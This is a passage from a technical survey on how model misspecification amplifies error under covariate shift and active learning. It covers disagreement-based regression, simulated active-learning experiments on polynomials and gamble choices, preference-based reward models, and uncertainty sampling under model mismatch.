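Some obvious repairs don't help either. Audibert's star algorithm, which can mix two members of the class, settles halfway between the tied predictors. It is then off by 0.25 on the strip, with a test error of 0.0625, and in general the error still grows in proportion to $C$. Another idea is to minimize the largest error instead of the average squared error, but label noise can make this method pick the wrong predictor. If a label is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, the correct prediction of 1/4 is off by 3/4 when the label is 1, while a prediction of 1/2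 is never off by more than 1/2.

### Disagreement-based regression

The stepped predictor ties with the flat one because of many small gains. It is better by 0.01 on fifteen sixteenths of the training inputs, and together these gains pay for a large loss on the strip. The method that Amortila and colleagues propose, disagreement-based regression, ignores the inputs where two candidates nearly agree. It chooses

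$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\,\max_{g\in\mathcal F}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n W_{f,g}(x_i)\Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big],$$

where $W_{f,g}(x)$ is 1 if $|f(x)-g(x)|\ge\tau$ and 0 otherwise. For a given threshold $\tau$, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Take a candidate $f$ and a rival $g$, and keep only the training inputs where their predictions differ by at least $\tau$. This is the filter.
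2. On those inputs, subtract the squared error of $g$ from that of $f$. Different pairs keep different inputs, some with noisier labels than others, and the subtraction stops this from distorting the comparison.
3. Repeat this for every rival, and record the largest difference as the score of $f$. A candidate compared with itself gets 0, so no score is negative.
4. Return the candidate with the lowest score.

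To see why this helps, suppose the rival is $\bar f$ and $\tau$ is at least $2\varepsilon$. Wherever $f$ differs from $\bar f$ by $2\varepsilon$ or more, $f$ is at least $\varepsilon$ from the truth, while $\bar f$ is at most $\varepsilon$ from it. So $\bar f$ is at least as accurate as $f$ on every input that the filter keeps. On the inputs that it drops, $f$ is within $\tau$ of $\bar f$ and so within $\tau+\varepsilon$ of the truth, which is the best one can expect, up to a constant factor. Because $\bar f$ is unknown, the method tries every rival.

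In the example, the flat predictor and the stepped one (at 0.899) differ by 0.299 on the strip and by 0.1 elsewhere, so with $\tau=0.2$ the filter keeps only the strip. The stepped predictor's score against the flat one is $(0.159-0.01)/16\approx0.0093$. The flat predictor's comparison with the stepped one is negative, so its score is 0 and the method selects it, with a test error of 0.01. The method needs few labels to do this. Of 320 labels, about 20 fall on the strip, and the method goes wrong only if about three quarters or more of those coin flips come up 1, which happens about 2% of the time.

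The main theorem uses a larger threshold, $\tau=3\varepsilon$, and guarantees a squared error on the target of at most

$$17\varepsilon^2+O\!\left(C\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

The 17 is $(3+1)^2+1$. In the example this threshold is 0.3, just above the difference of 0.299, so the filter keeps nothing, both predictors score 0, and the method may return either. This is consistent with the theorem, because the stepped predictor's error of 0.159 is below $17\varepsilon^2$, which is 0.17. The theorem improves on the $C\varepsilon^2$ of least squares only when $C$ is above 17. With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, least squares can have an error near 0.25, against at most 0.0425 for disagreement-based regression. Amortila and colleagues also prove a version with $\tau=2\varepsilon$, which lowers the factor from 17 to 10, but its statistical term shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. They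 don't know the best achievable factor.

The method needs no information about the target distribution, but it needs a threshold suited to $\varepsilon$. Because $\varepsilon$ is rarely known, Amortila and colleagues choose the threshold from the data. They run the method for a series of thresholds, each twice the last, and at each one keep every candidate that scores nearly as well as the best. They then take the smallest threshold for which some candidate is kept at that threshold and at every larger one. This leaves the guarantee essentially the same.

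Optimizing the objective is a harder problem. The filter switches on and off abruptly as the parameters of $f$ change, so the objective is neither smooth nor convex, and Amortila and colleagues see no efficient way to optimize it. They also leave open how common misspecification amplification is in practice.

### Closeness on average is not enough

So far we have assumed that one member of the class is close to the truth at every input. A weaker assumption is that some member is close on average over the training data. If we remove the flat predictor from the example, the class contains only the stepped one. Its average squared error in training is still 0.01, so the class is as good as before by this weaker standard. But any method that must return a member of the class now has a test error of 0.16.

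No algorithm can repair this, because no predictor in the class does better on the target. The 0.16 is now entirely misspecification error. The average error on the training data can't show whether the errors are spread out or concentrated on the inputs that matter later. A bound on the largest error limits how concentrated they can be, which makes the guarantee possible. Such a bound is a demanding assumption, though. A dose-response curve might fit well over the usual range of doses and be far off at the highest ones, and $\varepsilon$ would then have to be at least as large as the biggest error there.

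### A learner that chooses its own inputs

The lower bound assumes a sample that is already biased. It doesn't imply that an active learner would produce such a sample, and in the example a sensible one would not. Least squares picks the stepped predictor only if the strip receives at most about a sixteenth of the labels. The two predictors differ most on the strip, so a learner that queries where its candidates differ most would put every label there and choose the flat predictor.

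The same holds for any class of two predictors. Suppose one of them is $\bar f$ and all the labels are at the input where the two differ most. If least squares picks the other predictor, it is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth at this input, because it did at least as well there as $\bar f$. The two predictors therefore differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ at this input, and so everywhere. The chosen predictor is then within $3\varepsilon$ of the truth everywhere, and its squared error is at most $9\varepsilon^2$ on any target, even though the density ratio is infinite.

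An active learner also usually has more information than the theorem assumes. It typically picks from a list of unlabelled target inputs, so it can at least estimate the density ratio. In the original example, a learner with this information could weight the labels on the strip by 16 and the others by 0, and would choose correctly.

The upper bounds are harder to carry over because an active learner that uses earlier labels to choose later inputs doesn't draw them independently, and one that never samples some part of the target has an infinite $C$. An infinite $C$ makes the least-squares bound infinite, even for the moment-matched line, where nothing is amplified. Disagreement-based regression has the same problem, since $C$ remains in its statistical term. If the strip had no labels, the method's filter would have nothing to compare there, and a predictor could be off by any amount on the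 strip without penalty. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) extends the least-squares bound to Bayesian active learning by adding an interaction term, but it still assumes a finite class and a positive chance of sampling every candidate input.

Linear classes allow much stronger statements, because their shape ties the predictions at unvisited inputs to those at visited ones. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study a learner that labels only a few inputs, chosen by a nearly D-optimal design, and leaves the rest unvisited. If the class has $k$ coefficients and some member is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth everywhere, the least-squares fit to noiseless labels is within

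$$\varepsilon\,(1+\sqrt{2k})$$

of the truth everywhere. The number of coefficients takes the place of the density ratio. The reason lies in the predictive variance. The misfit at each labelled input shifts the prediction elsewhere by some multiple of itself, and the sizes of these multiples add up to at most the square root of the predictive variance, measured in units of $\sigma^2/n$. A D-optimal design keeps that variance at or below $k$, so a design meant to control noise also limits how far misspecification can spread.

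Lattimore and colleagues show that labeling so few inputs is not always enough to keep the error close to $\varepsilon$ everywhere. For some linear classes, the number of labels this requires grows exponentially with $k$. A learner that labels a random sample and is judged by its average error on the same distribution avoids this exponential growth. Its average squared error approaches the order of $\varepsilon^2$.

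*Beyond Least Squares* (Maran and Szepesvari, 2025) replaces $\sqrt{2k}$ with a sharper quantity from approximation theory, the Lebesgue constant $\Lambda$. This is the largest value the fitted function can reach when all the values it is fitted to lie between −1 and 1. With unlimited data, the fit is within $(1+\Lambda)\varepsilon$ of the truth everywhere, and for some true functions the error reaches at least about $(\Lambda-1)\varepsilon$.

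We can check the bound with the line fitted to the parabola $x^2$ from its endpoints at 0 and 1. The line with the smallest maximum error on this interval is $x-\frac18$, so $\varepsilon=\frac18$. A line whose endpoint values are between −1 and 1 stays in that range across the interval, so $\Lambda=1$ and the bound is $2\varepsilon=\frac14$. The fitted line, $y=x$, is off by exactly 1/4 at the midpoint. The argument of Lattimore and colleagues gives a factor of $1+\sqrt2\approx2.4$ for this design, which is nearly as good as the factor of 2 here.

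The constant depends heavily on the class. For inputs drawn uniformly from an interval, *Beyond Least Squares* lists values that grow in proportion to the number of terms for polynomials, logarithmically for Fourier series, and not at all for splines and wavelets, whose terms each cover a short stretch of the interval. Ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients to prevent overfitting, doesn't help, because the problem persists with infinite data. Adding well-chosen extra terms and shrinking only their coefficients can help, and for polynomials on an interval it keeps the amplification factor bounded however many terms the original class has.

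One version of Maran and Szepesvari's theorem allows any selection of inputs, provided the label noise is independent of them. This covers the linear learner that ranks inputs by predictive variance, but not learners whose choices depend on earlier labels. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) treats this fully adaptive case for classification. It assumes that some candidate is within $\kappa$ of the true label probabilities everywhere, and has the learner discard candidates more cautiously than usual so that this one is kept. But the guarantee applies only when $\kappa$ is no larger than the target accuracy, so it does not cover the case that matters most for amplification, in which the misfit is the main source of error.

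Adaptive learners can still do well when their model class is badly misspecified. In *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2026), Banerjee and Gopalan study bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees its reward. They identify conditions on the problem and the model class under which standard algorithms lose less and less per round relative to the best action, however wrong the reward model is. This doesn't remove the concern about regression, where the goal is to predict accurately across a target distribution rather than to choose good actions.

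### Reinforcement learning and later extensions

Amortila and colleagues developed their method for reinforcement learning, where a program uses rewards to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. In the offline version, the data are a fixed log of past actions, and a new policy may lead to situations that are rare in the log. If $C$ is the largest ratio between how often a candidate policy would meet a situation and how often the log contains it, the usual regression step adds a loss of order $\varepsilon\sqrt C$ from misspecification, and disagreement-based regression cuts this to order $\varepsilon$. (The root appears because this loss isn't squared.) The online version is closer to active learning, since the learner gathers its own data in sequence. The method also makes the misspecification term independent of coverage in this version, provided that a single fixed distribution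 would cover the situations that all the candidate policies meet. Under weaker coverage conditions, earlier lower bounds show that some amplification is unavoidable for any learner that uses a reasonable amount of data.

Later work has found a similar effect in models that generate sequences, such as language models. These models learn to predict each token, a short piece of text, from the true tokens before it, but in use they continue from their own output, so their inputs drift from the training data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a misspecified class, the squared distance between the generated and true distributions can exceed that of the best model in the class by a factor proportional to the sequence length $H$. With a well-specified class, the error bound doesn't depend on $H$ in this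 way. Any training objective that sums a separate loss for each token has the same weakness in the worst case. An estimator built on a min-max comparison, like disagreement-based regression, reduces the factor to a constant, but it is impractical to compute.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of sequence models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep the amplification factor close to constant as sequences get longer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, study the case where there are only two possible tokens and the learner must return a member of the class. Their efficient algorithm reduces the factor from order $H$, where $H$ is the sequence length, to order $\sqrt H$, or to the number of parameters if that is smaller. For sequences of 10,000 tokens, $\sqrt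 H$ gives a factor of order 100 instead of 10,000. They identify $\sqrt H$ as the smallest order that an efficient algorithm can guarantee in general. Whether efficient algorithms for regression under covariate shift face a similar limit is still an open question.

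## Simulated adaptive experiments on polynomials and on choices between gambles

The worst-case results concern a sample already drawn. Sloman and colleagues let a learner choose its own inputs in thousands of simulated experiments and compared it each time with random sampling. They began with polynomials, where the exact calculation for a line predicts much of what they found. They then studied choices between gambles, where earlier answers determine the next question.

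### Expected information gain

The learner in these experiments is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameters $\theta$ of its model, and updates this distribution by Bayes' rule after every label. A label is worth more the more it changes the distribution. If $p(\theta)$ is the current probability of a parameter value and $p(\theta\mid x,y)$ its probability after the label $y$ at input $x$, then Sloman and colleagues value the label at

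$$\log\frac{p(\theta\mid x,y)}{p(\theta)}.$$

The learner does not know the label in advance, so it averages this value over the parameters it considers possible and the labels they predict. The result is the expected information gain of the input, which also equals

$$H(y\mid x)-E_\theta\big[H(y\mid x,\theta)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is how unpredictable the label is now. The second is how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew the parameters.

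Suppose a learner thinks two parameter values are equally likely. If one value predicts "yes" to a question and the other predicts "no", the question has a gain of $\ln 2$, or one bit. If both values predict a 50% chance of "yes", the answer is just as unpredictable, but the gain is zero.

Both terms use the learner's own model, whether or not it is correct. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) says the criterion can fail under misspecification for this reason, because an experiment that looks highly informative under the assumed model may yield much less information.

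In linear regression with known noise, the learner expects a normally distributed label with variance $\sigma^2+\phi(x)^\top S\,\phi(x)$. The entropy of a normal distribution with variance $v$ is $\frac12\ln(2\pi e v)$, so the gain is

$$\frac12\ln\left(1+\frac{\phi(x)^\top S\,\phi(x)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The labels appear neither in this formula nor in the update of $S$ after a label at $x$:

$$S_{\text{new}}^{-1}=S^{-1}+\frac{\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top}{\sigma^2}.$$

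The linear learner's list of inputs therefore depends only on the model class, the prior and the assumed noise.

### Three model classes for a quadratic truth

In the main polynomial experiment, the true function was always a quadratic, $\beta_0+\beta_1x+\beta_2x^2$, and the target distribution was uniform from 0 to 100. Sloman and colleagues drew new coefficients for each of 1,000 runs from normal distributions centred on zero, with spreads of 100, 10 and 0.1. The label noise had a standard deviation of 100. The learner fitted a line, a quadratic or a cubic, and received 100 labels one at a time, either at the inputs with the highest expected information gain or at random inputs.

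They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood on 100 fresh observations from the target distribution. For comparison, they used least squares to find the member of each class that best fit the true averages at 1,001 evenly spaced inputs.

With the quadratic and the cubic class, active sampling lowered the loss faster than random sampling, and both approached the loss of the best-fitting model. The cubic class counts as well-specified because it contains every quadratic. With the linear class, active sampling led to a higher loss than random sampling.

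The exact calculation for a line suggests how large the disadvantage should be. If $\beta_2=0.1$, the quadratic term adds 1,000 to the output over the range. The best line misses this curve by about 75 (root mean square), which is less than the noise ($\sigma=100$). A line fitted to labels at the two ends misses it by about 183. By the earlier formula, endpoints are the better choice only when $n<24\sigma^2/c^2$. Here the curvature $c$ is 1,000, so the threshold is 0.24 labels, and a linear learner never has an early phase in which endpoints are better. At 100 labels, only about 4% of the true functions would be straight enough to favor endpoints.

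### Measuring the misfit and the harm

Sloman and colleagues also asked whether a more badly misspecified class suffers more. They measured misspecification by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution $f(x)$ to the best-fitting model $m(x,\theta^*)$, averaged over the target distribution:

$$D=E_{x\sim p}\Big[D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,m(x,\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

This is the average log-likelihood lost by predicting with the best-fitting model instead of the truth. When the model and the truth have the same normal noise, it equals the misspecification error divided by $2\sigma^2$. For the curve with $\beta_2=0.1$, it is $5{,}556/20{,}000$, or about 0.28.

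As before, active learning bias (ALB) is the loss of the actively trained model divided by the loss of the best-fitting model, minus 1. ALB rose with $D$ both when a linear model was fitted to quadratic functions and when a quadratic model was fitted to cubic functions. The correlation of 0.95 in the workshop version comes from the first case.

Sloman and colleagues point out that a change in the choice of inputs can't explain the linear result, because the linear learner chooses its inputs in the same way however much the true function curves. They saw the same pattern when they restricted the sample to part of the range without any active learning. They had expected misspecification to do its harm through the choice of inputs, since a learner that is more mistaken about the process should also be more mistaken about which inputs to choose.

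The effect must therefore arise when the learner fits its line to those inputs. With unlimited labels at the two ends, the squared misfit is six times that of the best line, so the loss exceeds the minimum by $5D$. The minimum itself is $\ln(100\sqrt{2\pi})+\frac12+D$, or $6.02+D$. This gives

$$\text{ALB}=\frac{5D}{6.02+D}.$$

Only $D$ varies from run to run, and the formula is nearly linear for small $D$, where most runs lie. A fixed choice of inputs should therefore produce a correlation near 1.

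The value of ALB is harder to interpret, because the log-likelihood of a continuous quantity depends on its units. Recording the outputs in hundreds would change 6.02 to 1.42. For $D=0.28$, this would raise the bias from 0.22 to 0.82, although every prediction would be the same. The difference between the two losses, $5D$, does not depend on the units.

### Assuming noisier data

Sloman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a learner that assumed a noise standard deviation of 1,000 when the true value was still 100. The bias disappeared, and active and random sampling reached almost the same loss. The workshop version describes the bias as only nearly eliminated.

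They considered two explanations. A noisier model spreads its predictions more widely and so overlaps more with the true distribution, which might make it less misspecified. Alternatively, the higher assumed noise might lead the learner to choose better inputs, since $\sigma$ appears in the update of $S$. To separate the two, they ran a control that gave the noisier learner inputs from the distribution the original learner had chosen. The bias fell by nearly as much as before. They concluded that the wider predictions caused almost all of the reduction.

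The control rules out the choice of inputs, but it doesn't establish that the noisier class was closer to the truth. In support of that explanation, Sloman and colleagues report that the largest value of $D$ fell from 4.44 to 1.85. For normal distributions with standard deviations of 100 and 1,000, however, the divergence is

$$\ln 10+\frac{100^2}{2\cdot1000^2}-\frac12+\frac{D_{100}}{100}\approx1.81+\frac{D_{100}}{100},$$

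where $D_{100}$ is the value under the correct noise. The formula reproduces the reported maximum, since $1.81+0.044=1.85$. It also shows that no run could have a value below 1.81. The average under the correct noise was only about 0.28 if the spread of 0.1 for $\beta_2$ is a standard deviation. (If it were a variance, a fifth of the runs would exceed the reported maximum of 4.44.) By this measure, the noisier class was more misspecified in about 99% of the runs.

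The bias disappeared in large part because of how errors are scored. In a normal model, the penalty for an error is its square divided by $2\sigma^2$, so raising $\sigma$ tenfold divides the penalty by 100. The table shows the same two lines scored under different assumed noise levels, with unlimited labels, no influence from the prior, and results averaged over the simulated truths.

| Assumed standard deviation | Loss of the best line | Loss of the endpoint line | Difference |
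|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.30 | 7.69 | 1.39 |
| 208 | 6.44 | 6.76 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 7.83 | 7.85 | 0.014 |

In every row, the squared error of the endpoint line, excluding label noise, is six times that of the best line. There is almost no bias in the last row because the two lines score almost the same. Even the best line scores worse there than the endpoint line does under the correct noise. The change would not have helped a user who wanted accurate average predictions, and it would have slightly hurt one who wanted a good log-likelihood.

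A smaller increase in the assumed noise does lower the loss. The errors of the endpoint line, including noise, have a root mean square of 208, and a model that assumes this much noise has a loss of 6.76 instead of 7.69. Its line is just as inaccurate, but its stated uncertainty now matches its errors. Treating the misfit as extra noise is reasonable when a model class can't follow the curve, but a standard deviation of 1,000 is nearly five times too large for this.

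The prior may also make the two learners' losses more similar. Each label adds $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top/\sigma^2$ to the learner's precision, so when the assumed noise $\sigma$ is ten times larger, each label counts for a hundredth as much. All 100 labels then have about as much weight relative to the prior as one label did before. This hardly matters if the prior is vague, because $\sigma$ cancels out of the fitted coefficients. With an informative prior, both learners stay close to their common starting point, so their losses are similar whatever they have sampled. Sloman and colleagues don't give the values of the learner's prior, so its contribution can't be calculated.

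A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that the prior can matter. It used yes-or-no labels whose probability followed a quadratic passed through a logistic curve, while the learner assumed

$$P(\text{yes})=\frac1{1+e^{-\varepsilon(\beta_0+\beta_1x)}}.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ represents noisier answers. At all three values of $\varepsilon$, active sampling led to a higher loss than random sampling, and the bias shrank as $\varepsilon$ fell but never vanished. If the coefficients can take any value, $\varepsilon$ doesn't change the model class, because dividing $\varepsilon$ by ten and multiplying both coefficients by ten gives the same probabilities. The class was therefore no closer to the truth at a low $\varepsilon$. Lowering $\varepsilon$ instead changed how far the coefficients had to move from the prior and how strongly each answer moved them.

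Sloman and colleagues recommend assuming more noise when an experimenter can't make the model class well-specified, but they warn that this weakens the inferences one can draw from limited data. The table also gives a reason to check the loss as well as the bias. A model so noisy that its predictions never change has no active learning bias, even if it predicts poorly, because the choice of inputs can't affect it.

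### Choices between gambles

The other main experiment simulates a common psychology task in which a person chooses between a gamble and a sure payoff of zero. The experimenter uses the choices to estimate how the person values risk. Sloman and colleagues randomly generated 200 gambles, each yielding a gain $G$ with probability $p$ and otherwise a loss $L$, a negative number. The target distribution weighted all 200 equally.

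The learner assumed expected utility theory, under which a person values a gamble by averaging the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the simplified version used here, the value is

$$V=p\,G^\alpha-(1-p)(-L)^\alpha,$$

and the person accepts with probability $1/(1+e^{-\varepsilon V})$. The learner had to estimate only $\alpha$, which describes how quickly people become less sensitive to larger amounts. Its prior was uniform from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon$ was fixed at 1.

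The simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, in which a person distorts the probabilities and gives losses more weight than gains of the same size. Sloman and colleagues regard it as the better description of how people make such decisions. Their version is

$$V=w(p)\,G^\alpha-w(1-p)\,\Lambda(-L)^\alpha,\qquad w(p)=e^{-(-\ln p)^\gamma}.$$

They drew $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and the loss aversion $\Lambda$ uniformly between 1 and 2. With $\gamma=0.5$, for example, a 1% chance counts as about 12% and an even chance as about 44%. They also made sure that no value of $\alpha$ in the learner's class could reproduce the person's behaviour.

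Each of the 1,000 simulations ran for 100 questions, and the score was the negative log-likelihood of the responses to all 200 gambles. When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, both sampling methods came close to the loss of the true model, and active sampling got there faster. When they followed prospect theory, active sampling led to a consistently higher loss than random sampling.

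Two gambles show why the choice of questions matters. Suppose a person has $\alpha=0.9$ and $\Lambda=1.5$ and doesn't distort probabilities. When offered a 20% chance of winning 40 and an 80% chance of losing 8, this person refuses about 91% of the time. The learner has no parameter for loss aversion, so it has to explain the refusals through $\alpha$. It comes closest at $\alpha\approx0.5$, which predicts 73% refusals. When offered an even chance of winning 30 or losing 10, the same person accepts about 99% of the time. A value of about 0.81 for $\alpha$ matches this rate. Both gambles would give the same $\alpha$ if expected utility theory were true, but here the estimate depends on how often the learner asks each question.

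Some gambles would reveal that expected utility theory is wrong, but the learner's selection criterion gives it no reason to offer them. One example is an even chance of winning or losing 10. Under expected utility theory its value is zero for every $\alpha$, so the learner always predicts 50% acceptance and the expected information gain is zero. A person with $\alpha=\gamma=0.5$ and $\Lambda=1.5$ accepts only a third of the time. Leaving out this gamble doesn't distort the estimate of $\alpha$, since the answer could not have changed it, but an experimenter who looked at the answers would have seen that the theory was wrong. Random sampling offers such gambles as often as they occur in the target distribution.

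### When the answers steer the questions

For a yes-or-no choice, the expected information gain is the entropy of the average acceptance probability minus the average entropy, with both averages taken over the learner's current beliefs about $\alpha$. Those beliefs depend on earlier answers. If loss aversion causes a run of refusals, the learner shifts towards a low $\alpha$ and then picks the next gamble to distinguish between low values of $\alpha$. The wrong model then affects which data the learner collects as well as how it fits them.

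Sloman and colleagues had expected this mechanism from the start, and the gamble experiment allows it to operate but does not show whether it made the bias worse. The linear experiments had already produced bias without any feedback from answers to later questions, and the gamble experiment has no control that removes only the feedback. One such control would ask one simulated person the questions chosen for another and fit the new answers. The loss that remained would be due to an unrepresentative set of questions, and any additional loss with the learner's own questions would be due to feedback. The feedback might even help, if unexpected answers moved the learner to gambles that it would otherwise have ignored.

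More misspecification again went with more bias, but the relationship was weaker than in the linear case. One would expect this if the questions varied from person to person, though other causes are possible. Two people can be equally far from expected utility theory for different reasons, one because of loss aversion and the other because of distorted probabilities. The measure of misspecification was also less exact, because Sloman and colleagues had no formula for the best $\alpha$ and used the trained model instead.

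They also tried a learner with $\varepsilon=0.1$, which assumes much noisier choices than the simulated people made, and this again removed the bias. In the logistic experiment the learner could compensate for a lower $\varepsilon$ by raising its parameter, but here $\alpha$ can't go above 1, so lowering $\varepsilon$ does change the model class. The warning about flat scores still applies, because most of the learner's acceptance probabilities move towards one half, which leaves less room for a good choice of questions to improve on a bad one.

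An experimenter can prevent feedback by fixing the questions in advance. Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, discuss this option for surveys that model each respondent as one of a set of personas simulated by a language model. They expect a fixed set of questions to be less efficient, because it can't adapt to the respondent, but possibly more robust to a wrong model. Fixing the questions doesn't always prevent bias, however, since the linear learner was still biased even though its inputs were effectively fixed in advance.

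### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models face a similar estimation problem. They show people two responses to a prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model to give higher scores to the preferred responses. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, much like the choice rule for gambles. Because comparisons are expensive, researchers have developed active methods for choosing them. A test of whether misspecification amplifies the sampling bias of these methods would compare active with random selection under both a correct and a misspecified model.

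*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) tests a related case in simulations. The goal is to learn which of several language models is best for each kind of prompt, and the method compares the pairs that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty. In the misspecified setting there are three models, and for some prompts the first ties with both of the others while the third beats the second 62% of the time. No set of scores can produce this pattern. Over 1,000 comparisons, adaptive selection still did better than uniform selection when both used the same estimation method, but the differences between estimation methods largely disappeared.

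This is evidence against a general rule that active selection backfires when the model is wrong. Two safeguards that the learner in the gamble experiment lacked make the result less surprising. The prompts arrived at random from their usual distribution, and the learner chose only which pair of models to compare on each. The method of Roy and colleagues also corrects for how likely it was to pick each pair, so frequently chosen pairs don't dominate the estimate.

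In the same simulations, three existing rules for choosing informative pairs sometimes did worse than uniform random sampling even when the Bradley–Terry models were correctly specified. A loss to random sampling therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is misspecified. Roy and colleagues attribute these losses to the rules being designed for other objectives.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the misspecification that arises when a learner treats a language model's preference labels as human ones. Language models often stand in for human judges, but their preferences can differ systematically from people's. The paper shows that a judge's errors may cancel out in a reference sample but not in the comparisons the learner selects for itself.

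One of their examples has three types of comparison, in which a feature differs between the two responses by 3, 2 and −1. People are indifferent in every case, so the correct reward for the feature is zero, but the judge prefers the first response 60% of the time. If the three types make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the sample, the errors cancel because $0.1\cdot3+0.2\cdot2-0.7\cdot1=0$, and a learner that ignores the judge's bias still finds the correct reward. With equal shares, the fitted reward is about 0.115. A learner that chose the comparisons most informative about the reward would use only the first type, where the feature difference is largest, and would fit a reward of about 0.135. More labels would not correct either value.

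In a larger simulation with 3,840 judge labels, Du and colleagues compared a model that left out the judge's bias with one that included it. The model without the bias term had a loss about 39 times as high, even though the learner's own formula had predicted that its loss would be lower. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from active selection, because Du and colleagues didn't also fit the model without the bias term to a random sample.

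Du and colleagues also tested selection rules on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of language models, with labels from 17 automated judges. All the rules used a model with a term for the judge's bias. Choosing the comparisons with the most uncertain outcomes gave a regret of 13.4 thousandths, against 4.9 for random selection and 8.9 for the initial model, which had seen none of the new labels. A D-optimal rule reduced the regret to 2.5, and their own method reduced it to 2.0. Active selection could therefore be much better or much worse than random selection with the same model and data. However, the measure of regret relies on a reference model fitted to other human preferences, and accuracy in predicting people's actual choices ranged only from 57.1% to 58.3% across the selection rules.

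*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used a program that always preferred the option with the higher true reward in its main experiments, but also compared active methods with their random counterparts on crowd-sourced labels from many people. On those labels, none of the active methods outperformed its random counterpart, and no method predicted the preferences well. Misspecification is a plausible cause, because a single reward function can't represent people who disagree. However, inconsistent answers alone could have had the same effect, and the experiment did not include a model that allowed for differences between annotators.

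## Uncertainty sampling when the model is too simple

Uncertainty sampling, one of the most widely used forms of active learning, requests labels where the learner's prediction is least certain, on the assumption that the learner has the most to learn there. In regression, the usual measure of uncertainty is the predictive variance, and the method works well when this variance rises and falls with the actual error. If the model class is too simple, the variance can fail to track the error, and this failure can't be detected from the variance alone.

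### Why the variance misses the misfit

Predictive variance measures how much predictions differ among the models in the class that still fit the labels. As labels accumulate, fewer models fit, and the variance shrinks. The variance doesn't measure how far the class is from the truth, so the remaining models' predictions can agree closely even when they are all wrong.

A line fitted to the parabola $x^2$ from labels at 0 and 1 has its highest variance at the two ends, where it is exactly right, and its lowest at the midpoint, where it is 0.25 too high. With 960 labels and a noise standard deviation of 1, the learner's standard deviation at the midpoint is about 0.03, an eighth of the actual error, and uncertainty sampling would still place the next label at one of the ends.

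A learner that estimates label noise from the data can count error from its own misfit as noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate this with a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The true function oscillated quickly with almost no noise at one end of the input range, and varied slowly with heavy noise at the other. At the oscillating end, the networks all made similar errors, so their disagreement, which is supposed to represent missing knowledge, stayed low. Their noise estimate there was far too high. A learner that queried where the networks disagreed would have neglected the region where their errors were largest.

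These networks were large enough to represent the function, but regularization, which favours simpler functions during training, had kept them from learning it. A large model can therefore behave like a misspecified one when labels are scarce.

### Splitting the error of a polynomial

*Understanding Uncertainty-based Active Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Rahmati, Fan and colleagues, 2024) derives the relation between variance and error for Bayesian polynomial regression with a normal prior over the coefficients. The error at an input $x$ is the average squared distance between the truth and a function drawn from the posterior.

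Suppose first that the truth has the same degree as the class and that its coefficients come from the learner's own prior. The expected error is then

$$2\,\phi(x)^\top S\,\phi(x),$$

which is twice the part of the predictive variance that comes from uncertainty about the coefficients. The factor of 2 arises because both the truth and the drawn function vary around the learner's average prediction. A learner that predicted with this average would have half the error. In both cases, the input with the highest variance also has the highest expected error.

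Now let the class have degree $p$ and the truth a higher degree $l$. The expected error becomes

$$P(x)+2\,\phi(x)^\top S\,\phi(x),$$

where $P$ is a polynomial of degree $2l$ and the variance term has degree only $2p$. When a learner fits lines to a cubic, it ranks inputs by a parabola, while the error follows a curve of degree six.

If the coefficients are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, this curve has a simple form:

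$$P(x)=\big(x^2-h_2(x)\big)^2+\big(x^3-h_3(x)\big)^2.$$

Here $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the lines the learner would fit to $x^2$ and $x^3$ at its labelled inputs. With many labels at −2 and 2, they are $h_2=4$ and $h_3=4x$, so $P(x)=(4-x^2)^2(1+x^2)$, which is 0 at both ends and 16 at $x=0$. More labels at the ends reduce the variance but leave $P$ unchanged.

A class of higher degree than the truth also breaks the exact equality, but does less harm. Its prior allows for terms that the truth lacks, so the variance overstates the error. In simulations by Rahmati and colleagues, the discrepancy was much larger when the degree of the class was too low.

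### One hundred random cubics

For these simulations, Rahmati and colleagues generated 100 cubic functions with independent standard normal coefficients. The pool contained 200 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, and the label noise had a standard deviation of 1. Each learner started with the label of one random input and used polynomials of degree one to five. It then labelled the rest of the pool one input at a time, either at random or in order of predictive variance. The researchers measured the error on a separate set of 500 inputs.

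Active sampling did better than random sampling with classes of degree three, four and five. For the linear and quadratic learners, it reduced error faster at the very beginning but soon fell behind. Rahmati and colleagues describe these learners as getting stuck in uninformative regions of the input space.

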